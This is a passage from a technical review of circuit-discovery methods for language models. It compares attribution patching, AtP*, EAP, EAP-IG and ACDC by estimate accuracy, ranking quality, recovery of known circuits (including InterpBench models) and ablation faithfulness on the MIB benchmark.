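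GradDrop also has a fixed overhead. Pythia-12B has 36 layers, so the additional backward passes take about as much compute as 37 forward passes, even when intermediate results are reused. Finding the most important node takes the equivalent of more than 40 forward passes, compared with about five for plain attribution patching with a perfect ranking. GradDrop therefore does worse on the summary score, which gives the first few nodes a lot of weight. It still saves compute when a researcher wants to find every important node. GradDrop helps less on datasets, because averaging over prompts already removes much of the cancellation.

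Kramár and colleagues recommend full AtP\* for single prompt pairs, the softmax correction alone for attention nodes on datasets, and plain attribution patching for neurons on datasets. They also found that AtP\* misses only a small minority of nodes. When a few of the top nodes are far down the estimated ranking, finding 90 percent of the top nodes takes much less compute than finding all of them.

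The random text pair was meant as a harder test because its corrupted prompt controls for nothing in particular, but attribution patching did only somewhat worse on it. Changing the direction of the patch caused a larger drop in agreement. On the IOI dataset, AtP\* agreed notably less well with exact effects from denoising than with those from noising, and Kramár and colleagues have no satisfactory explanation for this.

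These experiments test whether the estimates put the nodes in the right order, not whether they get the size of each effect right or how many nodes they overrate. The good results here are therefore compatible with the weak correlation on the docstring task. Even poor estimates can produce a ranking that saves a lot of compute, provided that someone checks the estimates.

### Errors in the size of the effect

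Zhang and Wang measured the sizes. They tested attention heads in models from five families, with 124 million to 9 billion parameters, and used the log probability of the correct next token as the metric. For IOI they swapped names. For Greater-Than and factual questions they replaced the token at one fixed position with a random one. Their main measure covers the five heads with the largest exact effects:

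*top-5 error = average |estimate − exact effect| over the five heads / range of all exact effects*

If the exact effects range from −0.5 to 2.0 and the estimates for the top five heads are off by 0.45 on average, the error is 0.45/2.5, or 18 percent of the range.

The table compares attribution patching with their curvature correction, applied in one step or in five shorter ones. All errors are percentages.

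| Model and task | Prompts | Attribution patching | One step | Five steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, IOI | 100 | 18.07 | 12.00 | 2.97 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, IOI | 50 | 19.78 | 8.42 | 3.54 |
| Pythia-410M, IOI | 280 | 22.34 | 47.48 | 18.03 |
| GPT-2 small, Greater-Than | 200 | 44.06 | 33.80 | 23.33 |
| Gemma-2-2B, factual | 55 | 51.71 | 43.16 | 40.66 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, factual | 55 | 53.19 | 50.50 | 48.69 |
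| Pythia-410M, factual | 55 | 68.65 | 65.58 | 64.41 |

On IOI, five steps removed more than 80 percent of the error in GPT-2 small and Llama-3.1-8B. A single step helped on 13 of the 14 combinations of model and task that Zhang and Wang tried, all except Pythia-410M on IOI. But on factual questions, the errors were high at first and remained high.

Zhang and Wang write that a single correction step reduces top-5 error for attention heads by 72 to 90 percent. Most of their top-5 results show much smaller reductions, including 34 percent for GPT-2 small on IOI and 5 percent for Llama-3.1-8B on factual questions. The higher figures match the reductions in median error over all heads. In Pythia-410M, the correction lowered that median from 4.1 to 1.1 percent, while the top-5 error on factual questions fell only from 69 to 66 percent. Attribution patching is thus quite accurate for a typical head,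 and more so with the correction, but a typical head has little effect on the behaviour.

Curvature may not cause all of the remaining error. With enough steps, the multi-step correction and integrated gradients along each head's own path should both converge to the exact effect. At ten backward passes per head, the two methods tied on seven of nine tasks, and the correction was slightly more accurate on the other two. On factual questions, their errors leveled off at almost the same value, for example 64.41 and 63.91 percent for Pythia-410M. More steps did not help integrated gradients for Pythia-410M on IOI prompts either, where the error was 17.26 percent with 10 steps and 18.47 percent with 35.

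If two convergent methods agree with each other but not with the exact effect, either the metric changes too abruptly for the methods to measure accurately, or the estimates and the patches measure slightly different things. Zhang and Wang do not determine which explanation is correct. If the second is correct, the straight-line approximation would account for only about 4 of the 69 percentage points on Pythia-410M's factual questions, and the table would make attribution patching look worse than it is.

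### Why one step failed on Pythia-410M

On IOI in Pythia-410M, one correction step more than doubled the error. Zhang and Wang attribute this to the size of the patches. The correction assumes that the curvature measured at the clean activation stays the same across the whole patch, which may not be true when the patch is large.

The sigmoid metric from earlier, 3·sigmoid(*s*), can show the same failure from a different starting point. Suppose a patch lowers *s* from 1 to −3, so the exact effect is −2.05. The slope at *s* = 1 is 0.59, which gives a first-order estimate of −2.36, slightly too large in magnitude but usable. The second derivative there is −0.27, so the curve gets steeper as *s* falls. The correction extrapolates this steepening across the whole patch and adds another −2.18, for a total of −4.54, but the curve is steepest at *s* = 0 and flattens below that. Splitting the patch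 into five parts allows the correction to account for this change, and the estimate becomes −2.10.

Using five steps reduced Pythia-410M's error from 47 percent to 18.03 percent, slightly below that of plain attribution patching. The theoretical bound on the error shrinks with the square of the number of steps, so a matching reduction would have left an error of about 2 percent. The much smaller improvement is another sign that something besides step length affects the error.

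A single correction step can turn a tolerable estimate into a bad one, and a researcher can't tell this from the corrected number alone. Running a second version with more steps would reveal the instability, but it takes more compute.

### The order of the heads

Zhang and Wang also compared the full rankings, using Kendall's τ. This measure looks at every pair of heads and asks whether both rankings put them in the same order:

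*τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite order) / all pairs*

For attribution patching, τ ranged from 0.35 on IOI in Pythia-410M to 0.72 on factual questions in Gemma-2-2B. If there are no ties, these values mean that about 68 and 86 percent of pairs are in the right order, compared with 50 percent by chance. Zhang and Wang call the ranking strong, which fits the upper end of this range better than the lower. The curvature correction hardly changed τ, by −0.001 to +0.015 in the cases they list.

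Kendall's τ gives a swap between two irrelevant heads the same weight as a swap between two of the most important ones. Because most heads have little effect, τ can be a misleading guide to circuit discovery. Gemma-2-2B had the highest τ on factual questions, but on an average prompt of this type attribution patching found only 47 percent of the five most important heads. In Pythia-410M it found 31 percent on the same type of question. On IOI it found between 78 and 88 percent, depending on the model.

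Agreement with exact patching also depends on how many top heads are compared. On Greater-Than in GPT-2 small, attribution patching found 70 percent of the top five heads but only 49 percent of the top 20. Five correction steps raised these figures to 83 and 54 percent. A random choice of 20 heads out of 144 would include about 14 percent of the top 20.

Attribution patching underestimated the effect of head 4.11 in GPT-2 small (L4H11 in Zhang and Wang's notation) enough to exclude it from a circuit made of the top 20 heads. Averaged over 50 IOI prompts, the head's exact effect was 0.765, the seventh largest of all the heads, but attribution patching estimated 0.174 and ranked it 27th. One correction step raised the estimate to 0.404, still only about half the exact value, and moved the head up to 12th. Attribution patching had already found the other 19 heads in the exact top 20, and the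 correction found all 20.

A researcher who verified the 27 highest-ranked heads would also have found head 4.11, but would have needed 27 exact tests per prompt pair. That is easy in a model with 144 heads. With millions of neurons, a similar error could place an important component hundreds of thousands of places down the list.

### Predicting which estimates are wrong

Zhang and Wang's reliability score *R* divides the curvature term by the size of the estimate, so a high value suggests that the estimate may be unreliable. For head 4.11, *R* was 1.32, well above their suggested threshold of 0.3.

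The test of the score used 3,600 estimates for heads and neurons in Pythia-410M. An estimate counted as bad if its relative error exceeded 50 percent. The area under the ROC curve (AUC) was 0.70, so a randomly chosen bad estimate had a higher score than a randomly chosen acceptable one 70 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

At the threshold of 0.3, the score flagged 40 percent of the estimates. It caught 89 percent of the bad ones (its recall), but only 36 percent of the flagged estimates were bad (its precision). About 3 percent of the unflagged estimates were bad. A low score is therefore fairly good evidence that an estimate is sound, while a high score mostly indicates that the estimate is worth checking.

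Many of the mistakes involve components that hardly matter. When Zhang and Wang divided the components into quarters by the size of the patch or of the exact effect, the AUC was above 0.97 in every quarter except the lowest, in all the models they tested. The score is erratic for components with almost no effect because their estimates are close to zero. Screening can sort components only by patch size, because the exact effects are not known beforehand.

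### Larger components and other replacements

Attribution patching is more accurate for small parts of a model than for large ones. In Pythia-410M, Zhang and Wang's median error was 4.1 percent for attention heads and 45 percent for the whole residual stream. For neurons, it was 35 percent when they patched the input, which still has to pass through the activation function, and 4.3 percent when they patched the output.

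Zhang and Wang estimated the effects of about 2,500 sparse autoencoder features in each of two layers of GPT-2 small on IOI. The estimates had a correlation of at least 0.9996 with the exact effects. A linear estimate suits these features because patching a single one usually changes the residual stream only slightly.

In *RelP*, Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared estimated with exact effects for the outputs of whole attention layers, whole MLPs and the residual stream. They used 100 IOI prompt pairs with the names swapped, and eight models ranging from Pythia-70M to Qwen2-7B. For MLP outputs in GPT-2 Large, attribution patching's estimates had a correlation of 0.006 with the exact effects, and RelP's modified gradient raised it to 0.956. RelP also did much better for the residual stream, but only slightly better for attention outputs, where attribution patching already worked fairly well.

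A few extreme values can bring a correlation close to zero even when other estimates are good. The first MLP in GPT-2 small, which Nanda had found hard to estimate, works almost like an extension of the token embeddings, so patching it changes nearly everything downstream. Still, a researcher who ranks whole layers probably cares about such components, and there are few enough layers to patch them all exactly.

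*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) studies two systems that turn camera images and written instructions into robot movements. In one of them, π0.5, estimates for whole layers were also poor. Their correlation with the exact effects was only 0.089, which is not statistically significant. For changes to the direction named in an instruction, attribution patching predicted the largest positive effect of any type of change, but exact patching gave a negative one. For the other types, the estimates followed the exact effects reasonably well in early layers and fell increasingly short in later ones. This contradicts Nanda's expectation that the approximation improves towards the end of a network.

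The error also depends on the replacement value. Zhang and Wang's median error for heads in Gemma-2-2B was 7.4 percent when they replaced a token at random, 16.1 percent when they took activations from another prompt, and 18.3 percent when they set activations to zero. On IOI in GPT-2 small, zeros again gave larger errors than activations from another prompt (13.2 against 4.9 percent), but in Pythia-410M zeros gave smaller ones (9.4 against 13.3 percent). Accuracy with one kind of replacement is therefore a poor guide to accuracy with another, even for the same model and task.

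Replacing the word at a fixed position with a random one can also leave the subject of a factual question unchanged or turn the prompt into nonsense. The exact effects then measure how the model responds to a disturbance, which may differ from how it recalls the fact. Zhang and Wang also tried matched factual prompts that swap one landmark for another, such as the Eiffel Tower for the Colosseum. On these prompts, one correction step reduced the average error by 54 percent in GPT-2 small and 59 percent in Pythia-410M, so the benefit does not depend on random words.

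### Scores designed for another target

In Zhang and Wang's main comparison, GIM had a significantly higher top-5 error than plain attribution patching on 12 of 13 tasks. On IOI in GPT-2 small, GIM's error was 54.71 percent and attribution patching's was 18.07 percent. On factual questions in Gemma-2-9B, the errors were 89.50 and 60.82 percent. The exception was Greater-Than in GPT-2 small, where GIM's error was 2.7 percentage points lower, although it still found fewer of the top heads.

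This does not show that GIM builds worse circuits. GIM is designed to credit redundant components, and that credit counts as an error here whenever the exact effect of patching one of them alone is near zero. Accurate estimates of single effects also do not guarantee a faithful circuit, as Zhang, Zheng and Wang point out in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*.

GIM's result also depends on which heads are included. In a separate comparison on 20 prompts with Pythia-410M, Zhang and Wang measured the error across all heads instead of the top five. GIM's error was 2.6 percent, compared with 4.4 for attribution patching, 2.9 for AtP\* and 1.0 for the curvature correction. The AtP\* figure needs some caution because Zhang and Wang wrote their own version, as Kramár and colleagues had released no official code. They describe its GradDrop as suppressing gradients from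 components whose activation region changes under the patch, not as dropping whole layers.

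## Tests against circuits already known

Researchers can also score a ranking by how well it recovers a circuit they already accept as correct, either because someone worked it out by hand or because someone built the model to contain it. EAP recovered two of three hand-found circuits better than ACDC, a much slower search, but did far worse than ACDC on models built to contain a known circuit. A high score doesn't guarantee that the recovered circuit can do the task.

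### ROC curves

The test sorts edges into those in the reference circuit and those outside it. Suppose a model has eight edges, three of them in the reference, and a method ranks them in this order, with 1 for a reference edge and 0 for any other:

1, 0, 1, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0

The true positive rate is the share of reference edges that the method keeps. The false positive rate is the share of the other edges that it keeps. Both rise as the circuit grows:

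| Edges kept | True positive rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/3 | 0 |
| 3 | 2/3 | 1/5 |
| 6 | 1 | 3/5 |
| 8 | 1 | 1 |

The ROC curve plots the first rate against the second for every circuit size. The area under it (AUC) is the chance that a random reference edge ranks above a random non-reference edge. In this example there are 15 such pairs. The three reference edges rank above 5, 4 and 2 of the non-reference edges, so the area is 11/15, or 0.73. A perfect ranking scores 1 and a random one averages 0.5.

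A method can have a good area under the ROC curve and still keep many wrong edges when the circuit is a small part of the model. In a model with 32,000 edges and a reference circuit of 1,000, a method with a true positive rate of 80 percent and a false positive rate of 3 percent keeps 800 reference edges and 930 others. Its precision, the share of kept edges that are in the reference, is 46 percent.

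A method can achieve high precision by naming only the components that are easiest to find. *Beyond Patching*, which compares gradients across paraphrases and needs no corrupted prompts, reports a precision of 1.0 for its ten top-ranked heads on IOI, but those heads make up only about 38 percent of the 26-head circuit.

### EAP against ACDC

Syed and colleagues compared EAP with ACDC on the circuits found by hand for IOI, Greater-Than and docstring. They ran EAP with each task's own metric, and ACDC once with that metric and once with KL divergence. EAP had the largest area under the curve on IOI, on Greater-Than and on average over the three tasks, while ACDC with KL divergence did best on docstring. They plot the curves but don't give the margins in the text.

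ACDC may not have been a strong baseline. In their course notes *Automatic Circuit Discovery*, Atkinson and Prakash (2024) report that ACDC's area under the curve was 0.596 across all the tasks in its original evaluation, compared with 0.692 for Subnetwork Probing, which learns by gradient descent which components to keep. They also describe ACDC's original result on the docstring task as poor, although ACDC later beat EAP on that task. Syed and colleagues, however, state in their preprint that ACDC had outperformed Subnetwork Probing.

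ACDC did better on a different check that used networks with shuffled query, key and value matrices. These networks should be unable to do the task, so any circuit found in them should be spurious. According to Atkinson and Prakash, Subnetwork Probing and an older gradient score for heads appeared to find circuits in these networks that did the task well, but ACDC did not. An ROC test on a working model cannot detect this problem.

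### How a rough estimate could win

EAP's estimates agreed only weakly with exact effects on docstring, so accuracy cannot explain why it did so well against a method built on exact patching. But an ROC test depends only on the order of the edges, and EAP separated reference edges from the rest well on IOI. Syed and colleagues found that the scores of reference edges had a standard deviation of 0.14, compared with 0.008 for the others. Only six edges outside the reference scored above 0.25 or below −0.25. The signs also made sense, since edges from the Name Movers mostly had negative scores and edges from the heads that work against the right answer mostly had positive ones.

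Some of EAP's errors may have helped it rank correct edges highly. The docstring edge with the largest inflated score carries the embeddings into a head in layer 1, and Syed and colleagues describe it as part of the docstring circuit. Exact patching gives this edge a much smaller effect, so EAP placed it near the top by overestimating it.

ACDC deletes edges one at a time, so it does not rank them by their exact effects in the intact model, and it may keep only one of two components that can replace each other. The IOI reference circuit includes backup heads, so a smaller circuit that works can still leave out heads that the reference counts as correct. EAP also ranks the backup heads poorly, but it can give high scores to several partly redundant heads that are active at once.

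Errors in the reference circuit also affect the comparison. In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) patched the heads and MLPs of GPT-2 small on 10,000 IOI samples and counted how often the model's output changed. Patching a component in the reference circuit changed the output 2.8 percent of the time on average, compared with 0.9 percent for a component outside it, but some components outside the circuit had larger effects than some inside. Patching the first MLP changed the output 99.9 percent of the time. This MLP is not in the reference circuit because Wang and colleagues did not study it, so ranking it first, though correct, counts as a false positive.

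Even the number of reference edges depends on who converts the published circuit into a graph. The IOI circuit has 1,041 edges in Conmy and colleagues' version and 963 in the one used by Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*

Random errors in the reference would pull both methods' areas towards 0.5. Errors could reverse the order of the methods only if they favoured one of them, and nobody has shown that they do. The separation of the IOI scores is the best-supported explanation, but it does not show whether EAP would also score higher against a reference without errors.

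### Models built around a known circuit

Tracr compiles a short program into the weights of a transformer, so the correct circuit is known in advance. The resulting models differ from trained ones in that most of their weights and activations are zero and each feature has its own dimensions. A trained model may store many features in the same dimensions.

Gupta and colleagues trained more realistic models around known circuits. They assign each step of a program to a component of a new transformer and leave the other components unassigned. Training then penalises three kinds of error:

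1. The transformer gives the wrong output on an ordinary input.
2. Patching an assigned component from another input does not have the same effect as replacing the matching step in the program.
3. Patching an unassigned component changes the output.

InterpBench contains 86 such models, 85 based on Tracr programs and one on a simplified IOI circuit. The programs do things like remove repeated tokens or detect spam keywords. Gupta and colleagues compared five discovery methods on 16 of the Tracr-based models and calculated an edge AUC for each.

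EAP did worst. A randomly chosen ACDC score was higher than a randomly chosen EAP score 91 percent of the time, counting ties as half. By the same measure, EAP-IG with ten steps beat EAP 89 percent of the time. ACDC beat EAP-IG 55.5 percent of the time, a small difference that was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.10). Gupta and colleagues conclude that EAP-IG is as good as ACDC on these tasks, but a test on 16 models could easily miss a modest difference.

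They suggest that EAP failed because the models' gradients were very small, possibly because the models were trained to perfect accuracy. For classification tasks, they ran EAP with cross-entropy loss, which is nearly flat when a model gives the right answer a high probability. At a probability of 0.999, the slope with respect to the right answer's logit is only −0.001. But small gradients alone would not explain the failure, since multiplying every gradient by the same small number would not change the ranking of edges. The gradients must also have been misleading about which edges mattered most, as they are for a saturated attention weight. EAP-IG samples gradients away from the clean prompt, which would explain why it did not fail in the same way.

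In a later test, one version of EAP-IG did better than EAP and another did slightly worse. Mueller and colleagues trained one model around a known IOI circuit for the MIB benchmark and obtained these areas, using corrupted prompts for the patches:

| Method | AUC |
|---|---|
| EAP-IG, interpolating activations | 0.81 |
| EAP | 0.73 |
| EAP-IG, interpolating inputs | 0.71 |
| Random scores | 0.44 |
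| Exact edge patching | 0.28 |

Exact patching did worse than random scores. Mueller and colleagues suggest that it may not always come first in their benchmark because they ran it on fewer examples and because it tests each edge separately. Neither reason seems sufficient to explain this result. Too few examples would add noise, which should bring the area closer to 0.5, not far below it. EAP also scores each edge separately and approximates the same exact effects, yet it reached 0.73. The result comes from only one model and may reflect some peculiarity of that model, but it shows that more accurate effects need not lead to better recovery.

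In 2026, Geng and colleagues tested how well circuits recovered from ten InterpBench models reproduce the models' answers. They ran each method 30 times per model and cut every circuit to the size of the reference circuit. They then replaced the signals on all other edges with activations from other prompts and counted how often the circuit gave the same answer as the intact model. Average agreement per model was 99.7 to 100 percent for EAP-IG's circuits and 96.6 to 99.4 percent for ACDC's. For EAP's circuits, it was above 95 percent on eight models but only 59 and 26 percent on the other two.

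### How far constructed models can stand in for trained ones

InterpBench models resemble trained models more closely than Tracr models do. For one task, Gupta and colleagues compared the weights in one MLP matrix with those of an ordinarily trained model. The KL divergence between the weight distributions was 0.16 for the InterpBench model and 6.87 for the Tracr model. Tracr's compiled circuits also seem easier to find, since ACDC's edge AUC was at least as high on the Tracr version as on the InterpBench version for all but five tasks.

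The InterpBench models are tiny, and each runs only one algorithm, whereas a language model runs many at once and its components may serve several of them. Gupta and colleagues argue that InterpBench is still a useful worst case, because a method that fails there will not give faithful results on large models. This argument doesn't hold for EAP if its failures come from the unusual gradients produced by the way InterpBench models are trained.

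The known circuits are also less definitive than their name suggests. Training for the 16 models in the comparison patched components outside the circuit one at a time, so those components could still matter as a group. When Gupta and colleagues mean-ablated all of them together, the accuracy of the 14 classification models ranged from 63 to 100 percent. They note that replacing so many activations at once can push a model into states it never normally reaches. For some later models, they patched several of these components at once during training to discourage them from acting as backups.

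### High overlap with low faithfulness

A circuit can contain nearly all the right components and still fail at the task. Hanna and colleagues found that the smallest EAP circuit that included at least 90 percent of the nodes in the hand-found IOI circuit had a faithfulness of 0 percent. The equivalent circuit for Greater-Than reached 51 percent.

Node overlap is a lenient measure because a head counts as recovered even if the circuit is missing the edge that carries the relevant information to it. Edge overlap can also mislead, because it weights every edge equally. On subject–verb agreement, EAP's circuit of about 250 edges overlapped more with the circuit from exact patching than EAP-IG's did, but it was much less faithful. Hanna and colleagues think the likely cause is one missing edge, from the embeddings to the first MLP.

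EAP-IG improved faithfulness without reducing overlap with the known circuits. It recovered the Greater-Than circuit with higher precision and a higher true positive rate than EAP, and the two methods performed about equally on IOI edges.

Hanna and colleagues also compared circuits across nine tasks. They measured overlap as the number of shared nodes divided by the number of nodes in either circuit, then ran each task's circuit on every other task. Node overlap correlated with faithfulness at 0.86, and edge overlap at 0.83. Circuits with almost no overlap generally failed on each other's tasks, but moderate overlap predicted faithfulness poorly. The circuits for naming a word's category and for naming a capital's country had a node overlap of 0.58. The category circuit had a faithfulness of 0.61 on the capitals task, but the capitals circuit had only 0.2 on the category task, a difference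 that the overlap score cannot predict because it is the same in both directions.

EAP recovered the IOI and Greater-Than reference circuits better than ACDC in Syed and colleagues' test, but ACDC's circuits performed better on both tasks in Geng and colleagues' runs. On IOI, ACDC's circuits matched the model's answer 94.7 percent of the time, compared with 90.5 percent for EAP's. On Greater-Than, they produced a valid year 98.7 percent of the time, compared with 95.8 percent for EAP's. The hand-found docstring circuit agreed with the model only 34 percent of the time, so a method that recovered it perfectly would still not have found a working circuit by this measure.

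Overlap with a reference circuit is more informative when that circuit works. Geng and colleagues replaced part of each reference circuit with other components while keeping its size fixed. Average performance generally fell as they replaced more of the circuit.

Geng and colleagues also argue against treating faithfulness as the final test of a circuit. They compared pairs of equally large circuits from the same method, scoring each by the KL divergence between its output and the model's. On four tasks with hand-found circuits, the circuit with the lower divergence did worse on new prompts in 15.9 percent of EAP pairs and 24.4 percent of EAP-IG pairs. It was usually only slightly worse in these cases, by an average of 1.8 percentage points for EAP and 1.1 for EAP-IG. They measured both divergence and performance on new prompts by ablating everything outside the circuit, so their comparison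 is between two ablation scores and gives no reason to go back to judging circuits by their overlap with known ones.

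## Tests of whole circuits by ablation

Researchers can also test a ranking by building a circuit from it, ablating everything else and measuring how much of the behaviour remains. In most of these comparisons, EAP-IG's circuits preserve at least as much of the behaviour as EAP's, and circuits from exact patching are not reliably better than either. But the order of the methods can change with the size of the circuit, the values used to replace ablated activations and how the score combines results across sizes.

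### Building a circuit from a ranking

The simplest method keeps the *n* edges with the largest absolute scores and gives every other edge its value from the corrupted prompt. Faithfulness is again (*m* − *b′*) / (*b* − *b′*), where *m* is the circuit's score, *b′* is the full model's score on the corrupted prompt, and *b* is its score on the clean prompt. Repeating the test for many values of *n* gives a faithfulness curve.

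The top *n* edges don't always join up. Suppose a model has these four edges, among others:

| Edge | Absolute score |
|---|---|
| A → B | 0.9 |
| C → logits | 0.5 |
| embeddings → C | 0.4 |
| B → logits | 0.1 |

The top two edges are A → B and C → logits. No edge in this circuit leads out of B, so A → B can't affect the output. C receives only corrupted inputs, so it behaves as it does in the corrupted run. Hanna and colleagues repeatedly prune nodes that have no incoming edges or no outgoing edges, which here leaves an empty circuit.

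They avoid most of this problem with a greedy search that works backwards from the output:

1. Start with a circuit that contains only the logits.
2. Look at all unused edges that lead into a node already in the circuit, and add the one with the largest absolute score.
3. Add the node that this edge comes from.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the circuit has *n* edges.

With *n* = 2, this gives the working path embeddings → C → logits. However, the search can't add A → B, the edge with the highest score, until it has added the weak edge B → logits. Some nodes may also lack an incoming edge, so pruning is still necessary.

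Hanna and colleagues found that circuits built by greedy search were more faithful than circuits built from the top *n* edges. Mueller and colleagues mostly used the top *n* edges in MIB, because only one of their methods needed greedy search to perform well.

### Six tasks in GPT-2 small

Hanna and colleagues compared EAP, EAP-IG and exact edge patching on circuits of 30 to 1,000 edges, built greedily, and tried up to 2,000 edges if no smaller circuit was faithful. The tasks included IOI, Greater-Than and subject–verb agreement. In the gender-bias task, the model continues "The nurse said that" with "she" or "he". In the capitals task, it names the country after "Tirana, the capital of", and in the hypernymy task, it names a category after "diamonds, and other".

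On IOI and gender bias, EAP and EAP-IG performed about equally, and exact patching did better than both. On IOI, the circuits found by exact patching quickly passed a faithfulness of 0.8, while those found by EAP and EAP-IG levelled off at about 0.6. This gap appeared with logit difference as the loss but not with KL divergence. On gender bias, the gap was smaller and disappeared above 500 edges.

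EAP-IG beat EAP on the other four tasks. Its lead was around 0.1 for small Greater-Than circuits and at least 0.2 for capitals circuits of every size. On subject–verb agreement, EAP's circuits had no faithfulness below 1,000 edges. Pruning removed everything from the 100- and 200-edge circuits and shrank the 1,000-edge circuit to 807 edges. This is the task where EAP missed the edge from the embeddings to the first MLP.

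On hypernymy, EAP-IG with KL divergence produced a fully faithful circuit at 2,000 edges, while EAP's circuit reached only about half of full faithfulness. Exact patching did not reach full faithfulness either. Hanna and colleagues suggest caution, since EAP-IG may have scored well by leaving out important heads that work against the right answer.

The faithfulness values are also hard to compare across tasks because the baselines differ. The last column below gives the faithfulness of a circuit whose metric is zero, meaning that it scores right and wrong answers equally.

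| Task | Clean score | Corrupted score | Faithfulness at zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 3.80 | 0.03 | −0.01 |
| Gender bias | 0.88 | −3.22 | 0.79 |
| Greater-Than | 0.81 | −0.46 | 0.36 |
| Capitals | 6.12 | −6.72 | 0.52 |
| Subject–verb agreement | 0.16 | −0.16 | 0.50 |
| Hypernymy | 0.21 | −0.07 | 0.25 |

On gender bias, a circuit with a faithfulness of 0.8 has a logit difference of 0.06, compared with 0.88 for the model. The model gives the opposite pronoun a higher logit on corrupted prompts. The circuit no longer does this, but it has hardly any of the bias the task is about. On IOI, a circuit with the same faithfulness has a logit difference of 3.05, which is 80 percent of the model's.

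### Why EAP-IG's circuits did better

EAP-IG outperformed EAP even though EAP ranked the full list of edges more accurately by Kendall's τ. EAP-IG's scores correlated more strongly with exact effects on every task, always above 0.8, but it generally identified more of the top edges in the exact ranking only when Hanna and colleagues compared the first 50 or so. A circuit's faithfulness can depend on a few such edges, as it did on subject–verb agreement.

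EAP-IG circuits were about equally faithful with any number of steps from 3 to 50, though two steps were too few on Greater-Than. The simpler version that averages only the clean and corrupted gradients matched EAP-IG on every task except subject–verb agreement. The slower method that interpolates activations one sublayer at a time did about as well as EAP-IG, but AutoCircuit's faster approximation of it did worse on every task except IOI. Most of EAP-IG's benefit therefore seems to come from including gradients away from the clean prompt, not from computing the integral accurately.

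In GPT-2 XL and Pythia-2.8B, EAP-IG again did better wherever the two methods clearly differed. Hanna and colleagues tested only 100 examples per task in these models and left out exact patching. Measuring the circuits' faithfulness took longer than any other step, including computing the gradient scores.

### The MIB benchmark

MIB applies the same kind of test to more models and tasks. The models are GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B. The tasks are IOI, two-digit addition and subtraction, multiple-choice questions about the colour of an object, and school science questions from the AI2 Reasoning Challenge (ARC), which has an easy and a hard set. The colour questions state the answer in the prompt, so they test only whether the model can pick the right letter. Mueller and colleagues evaluate each model only on tasks it does well, which leaves 11 combinations of model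 and task.

They measure each method at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1 to 100 percent of the edges, and summarise the curve in two scores. With *f(Cₖ)* for the faithfulness of the circuit that contains a fraction *k* of the edges, the integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) and the integrated circuit–model distance (CMD) are

*CPR = ∫₀¹ f(Cₖ) dk*

*CMD = ∫₀¹ |1 − f(Cₖ)| dk*

CPR is the area under the faithfulness curve, and higher is better. CMD is the area between the curve and 1, and lower is better. Mueller and colleagues approximate both areas by drawing straight lines between the ten measured points.

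A method whose circuits matched the model at every size would have a CPR of 1 and a CMD of 0. A method whose circuits recovered nothing until they included the whole model would still have a CPR of 0.25 and a CMD of 0.75, because of the straight line from 50 to 100 percent. Circuits made of randomly ranked edges also have a CPR of 0.25 and a CMD of 0.75 on IOI in GPT-2 small, which suggests that even a random half of the model's edges recovers almost none of the behaviour.

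The table averages Mueller and colleagues' results over the 11 combinations, using corrupted prompts both to find the circuits and to test them.

| Method | Mean CMD | Mean CPR |
|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG, interpolating inputs | 0.07 | 1.62 |
| EAP | 0.08 | 0.88 |
| EAP-IG, interpolating activations | 0.09 | 1.32 |
| Node-level attribution patching with integrated gradients | 0.30 | 0.91 |
| Node-level attribution patching | 0.38 | 0.54 |
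| Information flow routes | 0.56 | 0.46 |
| Random scores | 0.72 | 0.27 |

EAP-IG with interpolated inputs scores barely better than EAP on CMD. It is clearly better on IOI in Qwen-2.5 (0.03 against 0.16), but worse on the colour questions in the same model (0.14 against 0.08) and on the hard ARC questions in Llama-3.1 (0.22 against 0.18). Its advantage is much larger on CPR.

The node-level methods score individual neurons. Including a neuron counts as including its share of all the outgoing edges of its layer or head, so a circuit cannot keep a neuron and leave out the neuron's unimportant connections. On both sets of ARC questions in Llama-3.1, these methods had a CPR of 0.26, about the same as random scores.

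Information flow routes, a method by Ferrando and Voita, adds an edge when one component's output closely resembles the next component's input. It uses no interventions or corrupted prompts. Similarity alone is evidently a weak guide to which edges matter for a particular task, although the method's CMD of 0.18 on arithmetic was much better than its average.

Exact edge patching had the lowest CMD on IOI in GPT-2 small, at 0.02. But in Qwen-2.5 it scored 0.49 on IOI and 0.56 on the colour questions, far worse than the estimate meant to approximate it. Mueller and colleagues used fewer examples for exact patching, which may explain some of the difference.

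### Scores above 1 and below 0

A circuit has a faithfulness above 1 when its metric is higher than the whole model's. This usually means that the circuit leaves out components that work against the right answer. In the earlier example, four components have effects of 1.0, 0.5, 0.5 and −0.6, for a total of 1.4. If the corrupted score is zero, a circuit with only the three helpful components scores 2.0, for a faithfulness of 1.43, and one with only the harmful component scores −0.6, for a faithfulness of −0.43.

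Exceeding the model raises the first circuit's CPR, whereas CMD counts the excess of 0.43 as an error. Mueller and colleagues therefore use different circuits for the two metrics. They rank edges by signed score for CPR, which favours helpful edges, and by absolute score for CMD, which also keeps harmful ones. EAP-IG's CPR of 3.70 on IOI in Gemma-2 means that, averaged over circuit sizes, its circuits prefer the right name almost four times as strongly as the model does. These circuits isolate the components that help, but describe the model's normal behaviour poorly.

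Negative faithfulness scores are common in very small circuits. Elimadi (2026), in *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*, found that a circuit with only EAP-IG's top-ranked edge had a faithfulness of −0.97 on IOI. The corrupted prompts swapped the two names, so *b′* should be close to −*b*. If so, the circuit favors the wrong name almost three times as strongly as the fully corrupted model does. Elimadi suggests that ranking by absolute score adds edges with negative effects before the edges that counteract them.

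### The weight given to circuit size

CPR and CMD give equal weight to equal ranges of *k*, so half of each score comes from circuits with more than 50 percent of the edges. Circuits with up to 2 percent of the edges, the sizes that Hanna and colleagues aim for, contribute very little. A method that recovered nothing with up to 1 percent of the edges and everything with 2 percent or more would have a CMD of about 0.015, better than most of the results in MIB. This may be why EAP and exact patching have nearly the same CMD on IOI in GPT-2 small (0.03 and 0.02), although Hanna and colleagues found a large gap between them in small circuits.

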